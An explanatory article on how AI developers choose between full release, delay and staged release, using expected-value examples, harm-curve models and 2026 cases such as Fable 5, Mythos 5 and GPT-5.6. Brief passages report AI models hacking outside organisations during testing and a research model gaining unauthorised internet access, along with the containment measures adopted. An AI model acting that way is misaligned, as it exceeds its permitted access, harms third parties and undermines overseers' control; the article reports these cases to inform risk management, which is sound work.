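# Full release, delay or partial release: choosing how to deploy an AI model when advisers disagree and risk is nonlinear

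## The decision and the ideas needed to analyse it

A developer that has trained a new AI model has to decide who may use it, when, and within what limits. The decision may involve security staff, product managers, outside testers and sometimes government officials, and they often disagree. One adviser recommends opening the model to every customer, while another wants to hold it back until researchers understand its dangers better. Someone then suggests letting a few hundred vetted users try it first, which is appealing because each side gets part of what it asked for. Whether this is a good decision depends on how benefit and risk change as access widens, and on what the advisers disagree about.

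*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses several methods from older industries that an organisation might use to choose among deployment, delay and restriction. Cost-benefit analysis adds up expected gains and losses, decision trees lay out the choices in sequence, and robust decision making tests each option against many possible futures. According to the paper, whether these methods suit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is largely untested, and cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure. With numbers this uncertain, simple arithmetic is mainly useful for checking whether an argument about a release is consistent.

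### Full release, delay and the options in between

Full release means making a model available to everyone the developer would ordinarily serve. Under hosted access, the model runs on the developer's own computers and users send it requests, so full release means giving every customer access. Some developers instead fully release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then use to run the model on their own machines.

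Delay means not releasing the model for now and revisiting the decision later, which distinguishes it from cancellation. For example, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra in August 2026 but still intended to release it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

An intermediate option is any choice between delay and full release. It may limit who has access, what the model will do for them, how much they can use it, or when they get it. In a staged release, the developer plans a series of such options, each wider than the last, and decides between stages whether to continue. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

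Published safety policies give limited guidance on this middle ground. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay inside the company. These levels help a developer decide whether to deploy a model, but not how to release one that passes the test and could still assist an attacker. Landolt and colleagues compare three ways to do so: public release, an embargo, and pre-release to the people who defend software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of models with downloadable weights, lists a different set of options for a release committee: hosted access, pre-release to selected users, weights with safeguards, or no release of weights. A middle option is not always available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues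 for tiers in place of a choice between open and closed models, but still holds that a developer who cannot release a model safely must not release it at all.

### Exposure and capability

Exposure, written x, is how much of a full release takes place, on a scale from 0 (delay) to 1 (full release). It is distinct from capability, which is what the model can do. If a developer gives a model to 1,000 people this month and to ten million the next, exposure rises but capability doesn't change. Giving the original 1,000 users a stronger model instead would raise only capability. Filters that make a model refuse certain requests count as lowering exposure, because the underlying model can do as much as before.

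Risk can grow with a model's capability or with the number of people who use it, but a change in one does not reliably offset a change in the other. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon poses no weapons risk however many people use it, while one malicious user may be enough to cause harm with a strong model. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers mostly express acceptable risk as a capability threshold, which captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out circumstances that affect its probability, such as who the likely attackers are.

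The term "staged release" has been used for increasing either capability or exposure in steps. In 2019, OpenAI increased capability in steps by releasing the smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2 before the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that performance tends to improve with size, and that OpenAI wanted time to analyse the risks before it released the larger versions. Hosted releases more often increase exposure in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), for example, describes a procedure in which a system goes to a small, selected group of deployers and then to a wider base.

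A single number for exposure leaves out a lot, including who the users are. A thousand hospital pharmacists and a thousand anonymous accounts are the same share of ten million users, but few people would call them equally dangerous. The number is still useful because it lets us ask how risk changes as exposure rises from 0 to 1, which the term "limited access" leaves vague.

### Expected value and a running example

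Safety engineers commonly measure risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and they accept lower probabilities for more severe harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Decision theory extends the calculation to gains. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should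 carry it.

A release decision works the same way. Suppose that full release brings a benefit of 100, a catastrophe does 1,000 of harm, and delay has a value of 0. Adviser A puts the probability of a catastrophe under full release at 2%, and adviser B puts it at 20%. In A's view, the developer has a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of ending up with −900, which is the benefit minus the harm. The weighted average is +80. With B's probabilities, it is −100.

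| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under full release | 2% | 20% |
| Benefit of full release | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss (probability × 1,000) | 20 | 200 |
| Value of full release | +80 | −100 |
| Value of delay | 0 | 0 |

The figures are made up, the units are arbitrary, and neither describes a real model. Adviser A recommends full release and Adviser B recommends delay, although both did the arithmetic correctly.

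Full release breaks even when the probability of harm is 10%, because the expected loss then equals the benefit. A and B give opposite advice because one estimates the probability to be above 10% and the other below it. If their estimates had been 2% and 9%, they would still have disagreed about the danger, but both would have recommended release.

The probabilities are degrees of belief, because nobody can release the same model a hundred times and count the catastrophes. The outcome of one launch is therefore only weak evidence about which adviser is right. A launch that causes no harm does not prove B wrong, since B gave it an 80% chance of going well.

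Expected value also has rivals. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on them, describes expected value as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities soon arise with AI, because an honest adviser may be able to offer only a range, say 2% to 20%, with no view on where in that range the truth lies.

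### Irreversibility and the default

An irreversible choice is one that no later choice can undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because no one can recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. It is also easier for users to remove the safeguards from published weights and run the model where nobody monitors it. With hosted access, the developer can update or withdraw the model. Withdrawal stops further use but does not repair harm that users have already caused, such as data theft.

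Delay is easier to reverse than release, because the developer can release next month what it held back this month. But users go without the model in the meantime, and waiting may bring little new information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A developer faces a similar dilemma, partly because tests before deployment do not reliably predict risk in real use, and some of the evidence that would settle a disagreement about release may appear only after the model is released.

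The default is what happens if the advisers reach no agreement. Bargaining theorists call it the status quo or the disagreement point. In the running example the default is delay, so A has to persuade B. A company might instead have announced a launch date that stands unless everyone agrees to move it. The default would then be worth +80 to A and −100 to B, and B would have much more reason to accept a compromise.

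Adding the same amount to every option's value, or multiplying all the values by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of the options, so an analyst can set delay at 0 and measure the others from there. Delay can have a value of 0 even if the developer and its users lose something by waiting, because that loss is already included in the 100 that full release gains over delay.

### Disagreement over facts and over values

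Advisers may disagree about facts, such as how likely harm is and how it would come about. Facts here include forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Advisers may also disagree about values, meaning how much harm is acceptable and in return for what.

A and B disagree over facts, but a disagreement over values could lead to the same advice. Suppose B accepts A's 2% but counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The expected loss is again 200, and full release is again worth −100. Nobody could tell from B's recommendation alone whether the disagreement was over facts or values, but the remedies differ. If B objects because they put the probability at 20%, a safety test that convinces them of the 2% ends the dispute. The same test would not help if B objects because of the size of the loss, since B already accepts the 2% and will object to any probability above 1%.

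Research on public debates about AI suggests that disagreements usually stem more from beliefs about facts, causes and the future than from values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, beliefs about cause and effect made up about 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts about 26%, claims about the present state of the world 19%, and values 11%. These proportions may not hold for a release committee, and they may understate the role of values because speakers often leave their values unstated, although the method tries to recover unstated premises. The proportions also vary by subject. Values seemed to play a larger part in arguments over AI companions,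 though that sample was too small to be sure.

Even a disagreement over facts can be very hard to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in spring 2023 in which 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median worried participant's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. These forecasts covered most of a century, and a question about one model may be easier to settle. The tenfold gap between A and B is also much smaller than the gap between these groups, but a developer should not count on further discussion to close it.

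Agreement among advisers can also mislead. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, discuss what economists call spurious unanimity, where people with different beliefs and tastes back the same option only because those differences cancel out. Suppose one adviser gives a catastrophe a 20% probability and values the loss at 400, while another gives it 2% and values the loss at 4,000. Both calculate an expected loss of 80, value full release at +20 and support it. Averaging their figures gives a probability of 11% and a loss of 2,200, so the expected loss is 242 and full release is worth −142. A developer learns more by asking advisers for their probabilities and valuations separately, even when they all recommend the same option.

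Most of the formal models relevant to release decisions deal with disagreement over facts. The advisers, like A and B, measure benefit and loss on the same scale but disagree about probabilities. If benefit and risk both shrink in proportion to exposure, serving half the users is worth +40 to A, whose preferred option is worth +80, and −50 to B, whose preferred option is worth 0. It still looks like a natural compromise, because neither side loses outright. But risk may not shrink in proportion, and a small release may teach the developer something that changes the next decision. We therefore need to work out when an intermediate option is better than both extremes and when it only looks fair.

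## Partial release and delay in practice

A developer controls exposure indirectly, by deciding who gets an account, which requests the model answers, how much each customer may use it, whether to publish the weights, whether staff try the model before customers do, and when each step happens. These limits guard against different harms, so a committee can agree on "limited access" without reducing the danger that worries one of its advisers.

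### What each limit reduces

| What the developer limits | Harms it reduces | Harms it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Users: only vetted people or organisations get access | Misuse by strangers, such as criminals with anonymous accounts | Misuse by an approved user or through a stolen login; theft of the weights; misconduct by the model inside the company |
| Functions: safeguards block some requests, or the public gets a weaker version | Dangerous help for ordinary users | Requests that slip past the safeguards; theft of the weights; misconduct inside the company |
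| Volume: quotas or high prices | Harms that take many requests, such as mass fraud | Harms that take one good answer; theft of the weights |
| Weights: hosted access only | Altered copies that nobody can monitor or recall | Misuse through the hosted service; theft of the weights |
| Internal use first: staff use the model before customers do | Faults that show up in ordinary work | Misconduct inside the company; tricks that only a malicious user would try |
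| Time: everyone outside waits | Harms that better safeguards or security would prevent, if someone builds them during the wait | Harms that nobody works on; theft of the weights and misconduct inside the company in the meantime |

Someone who steals a model's weights from the developer's computers doesn't need a customer account, and can remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloads published weights.

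Several developers reported in 2026 that their models had misbehaved during testing, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists some of the cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three outside organisations. Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking skills, in one case by guessing passwords. Releasing the models to fewer customers would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened while the developers were testing the models or having them tested.

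These harms also complicate the comparison with delay, because an unreleased model still exists on the company's servers. The running example assumes that delay carries no risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that 5 of adviser B's 20 percentage points come from theft of the weights, and that B thinks theft is equally likely whether or not the company releases the model. Release then adds only 15 points of risk, so its value compared with delay is 100 − 150 = −50, rather than the −100 B first calculated. If theft accounted for 12 of the 20 points, release would add only 8 and would be worth +20, so B should recommend it. The company could ask each adviser how much of the danger would remain if it released nothing, because reducing that part requires better security rather than a smaller launch.

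Developers often limit usage for commercial reasons. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in subscription plans for two weeks after its June 2026 launch. It planned to charge separately for usage after that, until it had enough computing capacity to return the model to the plans. A charge like this lowers exposure, but it deters a curious student more than a well-funded attacker, so risk may fall much less than use.

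Delaying a model's public release can also slow competitors, who learn from a leading model once it is public, for instance by training their own models on its answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held new models back for longer, they would keep improving them at the same speed, but Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. However, spies could still steal the weights, and ideas would still leak.

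### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was the first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model over fears of misuse. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released it in stages, though no government had asked it to. It first published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

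Meanwhile, OpenAI let researchers at several universities study the larger versions. A group at Cornell asked people how credible they found the generated text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so the larger model seemed to add little persuasive power. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 to everyone as downloadable weights, so it had no control over users and could not withdraw a version if the release went badly. It could only withhold the next version, and withholding a model only delays access until someone else builds a similar one. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

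### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By 2026 the leading American developers mostly offered hosted access, which allows much finer limits. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises an April TIME article that described a growing habit of restricting the most capable models because of their possible uses in hacking and biology, with GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples. Anthropic then offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that were securing their software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that the company kept Mythos from general release for four months in all.

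On 9 June Anthropic launched its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It offered the model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same model with fewer safeguards. Both versions cost the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

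This arrangement is hard to place on a single scale of exposure because the release was close to full for ordinary programming or writing, but close to a small trial among approved partners for hacking. A developer that can separate functions in this way may be able to keep most of the benefit while limiting one kind of harm, if the safeguards detect the dangerous requests. The safeguards also hinder legitimate users, since someone repairing a flaw often asks the same question as someone planning to exploit it.

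The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to TechCentral. It may have done so because developers seldom know the nationality of people using a hosted service. The case shows how quickly a developer can reverse a hosted release, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2.

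Two weeks later, on 26 June, Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to provide Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some "trusted" American organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although TechCentral cited an Axios report that the government might lift its limits within about a week. Officials seem to have had more confidence in choosing the users than in filters between the public and the same underlying model. By November Anthropic was again offering both versions, and on the 9th it released updates to them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

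### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, talked to the company about it. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

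OpenAI went ahead on those terms on 26 June. About 20 partners received access at first, and OpenAI gave their details to the authorities but did not name them publicly. The launch covered Sol, the most advanced model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The company had already shown the government its plans and described what the models could do.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month creating a voluntary framework for such launches. The framework lets developers offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to TechCentral, American officials said early access would help them spot threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before companies deployed the models widely.

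OpenAI presented the small launch as a short-term step and the surest route to broader availability "in the coming weeks", but it did not say what finding would have kept the model from the wider public. Without such a condition, a staged release is hard to distinguish from a launch with a waiting list. Neither the government's approval of customers nor the delay protected the weights from theft, although officials who examine a model early might notice weaknesses in how the developer protects it.

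### Pauses and delays in autumn 2026

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for gaps. A central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

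Restricting customer access would not have helped here, because the problem arose before the model had any customers. The pause stopped the activity that had gone wrong until the company had better controls. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Delay can mean halting a rollout, which limits exposure, or halting a training run, which slows the growth of capability.

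Anthropic used both kinds of delay in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely, and he announced several steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

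Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions) before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research projects continue.

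Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. The company has stated this condition for ending the delay, but it also decides when it has met the condition.

Anthropic's other step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that security and alignment work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait is meant to guard against a runaway cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one faster than people can check it. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and wants legislation that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

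### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that a six-week delay in training would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports this figure and adds that the model behind it probably underestimates the delay slightly. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can still look for better training methods and test them on a smaller scale while the large run waits, so much of the progress toward stronger models continues.

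According to the same model, the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic applied it throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, because the company would wait again after each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

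| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
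| 60–90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland says the figures for the 60–90-day wait are highly uncertain. They also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates do not confirm each other, since they come from the same model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock say a wait has only a modest effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On that view, a rule that restricts only the newest model has few drawbacks and does little to slow progress, for the same reason.

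Critics who want a full stop find even the longer wait inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would then delay that AI by 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. Häggström argues that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should delay it whether or not its competitors do the same.

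Amodei, by contrast, called the six-week delay very substantial because the top American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. Both sides can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The value of the delay depends both on that date and on what Anthropic does in the meantime. Anthropic has moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and is raising the number to well over 100. Business Today also reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing systems to make its weights harder to steal. If the next model is two days late but much better protected, the risk of theft may fall by far more than it would from a two-day wait alone. A commenter on *Amodei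 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) similarly says that moving researchers to safety work is a costly step in its own right. Another asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

Outsiders can't easily settle that question. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone judges when it is ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market debut. Tech Trenches finds it more believable that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but says the earlier disclosure also suggests that the November announcement repackaged old news. Anthropic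 has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could in principle check the dates, and a published finding from them would be better evidence than the company's own account.

### Who gets access, and who decides

When the government approves customers one by one, officials can favour some companies over others, and rejected companies may never learn why. Altman said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also warned that this approval process could keep useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners, and said it should not become permanent.

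The government cited national security, saying it wanted to find threats before the models spread. The executive order partly addresses the worry about permanence, since its framework is voluntary and the early look lasts at most 30 days. It does less for customers left off the preview list. The treatment of Anthropic that same month gave companies reason to doubt how voluntary such arrangements would remain.

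Developers also have conflicts of interest when they choose their own partners. They have commercial reasons to prefer large customers, and they gain from judging their own models safe. Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, but wants a clearly defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still supports the power to block, arguing that companies can't be trusted to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest. That is a stronger argument for letting officials stop a launch than for letting them choose its customers, because stopping a launch requires far fewer judgements about individual firms.

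Unequal access is a separate complaint, and it would remain even if the selection were fair. Apple could use Mythos 5 as a Glasswing partner, while a small software company had to use Fable 5 with its safeguards. Releasing two versions partly answers the complaint, because people outside the programme got the same model for most purposes. A launch only to selected partners gives outsiders nothing until access widens, and it can leave them worse off than a delay would if a competitor with access uses the model to take their customers. The competitor's gain is then larger than the overall benefit, so an adviser who assumes that serving a tenth of the users brings a tenth of the benefit of full release may be too optimistic.

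## When a middle option beats both extremes

Nonlinear risk can count for or against a limited release. People who favour one often argue that a small launch should carry much less than its share of the danger, which may be true if risk rises slowly at first and faster as exposure grows. But risk is also nonlinear if the first few users bring most of the danger, and then a limited release gives the developer most of the risk and little of the benefit. Risk may even accelerate with exposure and level off with capability, or the reverse.

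The scale used to plot risk also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the hazard rate for human extinction (the chance per unit of time) rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption. Plotted against consumption itself, the hazard rate follows a curve that flattens. Risk from a release could follow the same pattern. Suppose every tenfold increase in users, from 1,000 up to ten million, adds the same amount of risk. The risk would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but a developer that stopped at 100,000 users would take on half of the added risk while reaching only 1% of the users in a full release.

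### The value of a partial release

Let h(x) be the share of the full-release risk that is present at exposure x, so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If p is the probability of a catastrophe under full release, the net value of exposure x in the running example is

V(x) = 100x − 1000p·h(x)

The term 100x is correct only if benefit rises in proportion to exposure. If p is 11%, the average of adviser A's 2% and adviser B's 20%, full release is worth 100 − 110 = −10, slightly worse than delay. Whether a committee should average its advisers' probabilities is a separate question.

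Stopping at x beats delay if the release up to that point brings more benefit than harm. It beats full release if going the rest of the way would bring more harm than benefit. Both are true when

h(x)/x < 1/(10p) < (1 − h(x))/(1 − x)

The left side is the average risk per unit of exposure up to x, and the right side is the average over the remainder. Between them is the break-even level, about 0.91 when p is 11%. The early part of the release therefore has to be safer per user than the later part, and the break-even level also has to fall between the two averages. It won't if p is so low that even the riskiest users are worth serving, and it may not if p is very high, because then even the safest users may not be worth serving.

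If the curve is smooth, it is enough to check its slope at each end. Writing h′ for the slope, some exposure strictly between 0 and 1 must be best if

1000p·h′(0) < 100 < 1000p·h′(1)

A middle option beats both extremes when the first user adds more benefit than harm but the last user adds more harm than benefit. The developer should stop expanding access where the next user would add as much harm as benefit. The harm curve can't be bending downward at that point, or net benefit would be at a local minimum instead of a maximum.

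### Four shapes of harm

The net value of a release at p = 11% depends heavily on the shape of h:

| Exposure | Proportional harm (h = x) | Convex harm (h = x²) | Saturating harm (h = √x) | Indivisible harm (h = 1 for any release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (delay) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | +18 | −30 | −85 |
| 0.45 | −4.5 | +23 | −29 | −65 |
| 0.75 | −7.5 | +13 | −20 | −35 |
| 1 (full release) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

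Harm is proportional to the number of users when the developer admits them at random and each has the same small chance of doing harm independently of the others, such as by defrauding a stranger. Half the users then commit half the fraud. Net value changes in a straight line as more users are admitted, so the best choice is always either full release or delay. At 11%, it is delay, and a partial release still loses value, though less than a full release.

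Convex harm can arise when users' actions combine. For example, the danger may come from pairs of trading firms whose copies of the model react to each other, and a tenth as many firms make only about a hundredth as many pairs. Harm would also be convex if moderators could cope with a thousand fake accounts but not a million, or if the developer admitted the safest customers first. With h = x², the best exposure is 0.05/p, or about 0.45, and a release at that exposure is worth about 23. The developer doesn't need to find that figure exactly, because every release below an exposure of about 0.91 beats both extremes.

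If A and B both accept this curve, B no longer recommends delay. At B's estimate of 20%, the best choice is to serve a quarter of the users, which is worth +12.5. B would want this limited release even if A had no say. A still recommends full release, worth +80, because a middle option is best on this curve only when p is above 5%.

Harm saturates when the most dangerous users come first. Criminals may have more reason than most customers to sign up for a new hacking model on its first day, and a single attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. With h = √x, the first quarter of the exposure brings half the risk, so the developer gains 25 and expects to lose 55, for a net of −30. When harm saturates and benefit is proportional to exposure, one of the extremes is at least as good as anything between them.

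Probability can also saturate because a catastrophe needs to happen only once. Gan's economic model of how fast to develop AI (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026) adds up the hazard over time to get a total H, then converts it to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. If hazard is proportional to exposure, the same formula applies to a release, and halving exposure cuts an 11% risk to 5.7%, almost exactly half. If full release carried a 75% risk, halving exposure would leave 50%, or two thirds of the risk. This effect therefore matters little in the running example, and a strongly saturating curve at 11% needs some other cause, such as criminals signing up first.

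When harm is indivisible, any release brings all of it. If a developer gives the weights to 1,000 people and one of them posts the files online, anyone can get them. Each further user then adds benefit and no risk, so the only sensible choices are full release and delay. Even A, who values full release at +80, would value a release to a tenth of the users at −10 and would prefer delay to that.

A real model may pose several of these dangers at once. Suppose half of the 11% is convex and half is indivisible. The best release level is then about 0.91, but its value is −9.5, so delay is better. A committee with convincing evidence that the harm from one danger is convex still needs to ask about the others.

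### Jensen's inequality

These results follow from Jensen's inequality. The height of a convex curve halfway between two points on it is never more than the average of the heights at those points, and for a concave curve it is never less.

A developer could serve half the users or toss a coin between delay and full release. Both options serve half the users on average and have an expected benefit of 50. The coin toss has an expected harm of 55, the average of 0 and 110, so it is worth −5. Serving half the users has an expected harm of 27.5 if harm is convex, which makes it worth +22.5, and about 78 if harm saturates, which makes it worth about −28.

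Jensen's inequality compares the middle option with the average of the extremes, but a developer can choose the better extreme instead of tossing a coin. With convex harm and A's 2%, serving half the users is worth +45, which is more than the coin toss (+40) but much less than full release (+80). Convex risk alone therefore doesn't make the middle option best.

The inequality applies to net value, so how benefit grows with exposure matters as much as how harm does. If the developer can first serve the people who gain most from the model, so that benefit is 100√x, a middle option can be best even when harm is proportional to exposure. At p = 11%, the best exposure is about 0.21, worth about 23. An extreme can be best instead if the first customers mostly use the model to take business from competitors.

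### A threshold of unknown position

So far the model's capability has been fixed. A developer might instead release a weaker version to everyone. This works well if risk jumps at some threshold, such as the point where a model can plan and carry out a serious attack without expert help, and the developer knows where the threshold is. The developer can then release a model just below the threshold, but usually nobody knows where it is.

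Economists have studied similar problems with natural resources. *A Class of Singular Control Problems* (2025) describes a growing literature in which a decision-maker draws down a valuable reserve, and a tipping point comes when the reserve falls below an unknown level. The decision-maker knows only how likely each possible level is.

The same approach works for capability. Let r be the probability of a catastrophe once a model has passed the threshold, with no risk below it. The overall probability for a model of capability c is then r times the probability that the threshold lies at or below c. Each extra point of capability adds r times the probability that the threshold lies within that point. If the threshold has a single likeliest position, each point up to that position is more likely to contain it than the one before, so risk is convex for weaker models. Beyond that position, each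 point is less likely to contain the threshold than the one before, so risk rises more slowly and saturates for stronger models.

Suppose capability is a score on a 100-point test. The threshold is uncertain and follows a bell curve centered on 60 with a standard deviation of 5, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 55 and 65. Let r be 22%. A model that scores 60 then has a 50% chance of having passed the threshold and an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the running example. The table compares each of three models with a version that scores five points lower. The stronger model brings a benefit of 100 and the weaker one 90.

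| Scores (stronger, weaker) | Chance of having passed the threshold | Probability of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 45 | 2.3%, 0.1% | 0.5%, 0.03% | 94% | +95, +90 |
| 60, 55 | 50%, 16% | 11%, 3.5% | 68% | −10, +55 |
| 70, 65 | 98%, 84% | 21.5%, 18.5% | 14% | −115, −95 |

For the model at 60, giving up five points makes a release clearly worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. For the model at 70, giving up five points removes little of the risk, because the weaker version has probably passed the threshold too. For the model at 50, it removes nearly all of the risk, but the risk was already small, so the developer gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of about 5.

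A weaker version helps less when the threshold's position is more uncertain. If the standard deviation is 20 instead of 5, going from 60 to 55 removes only a fifth of the risk, and the weaker model is worth about +2.

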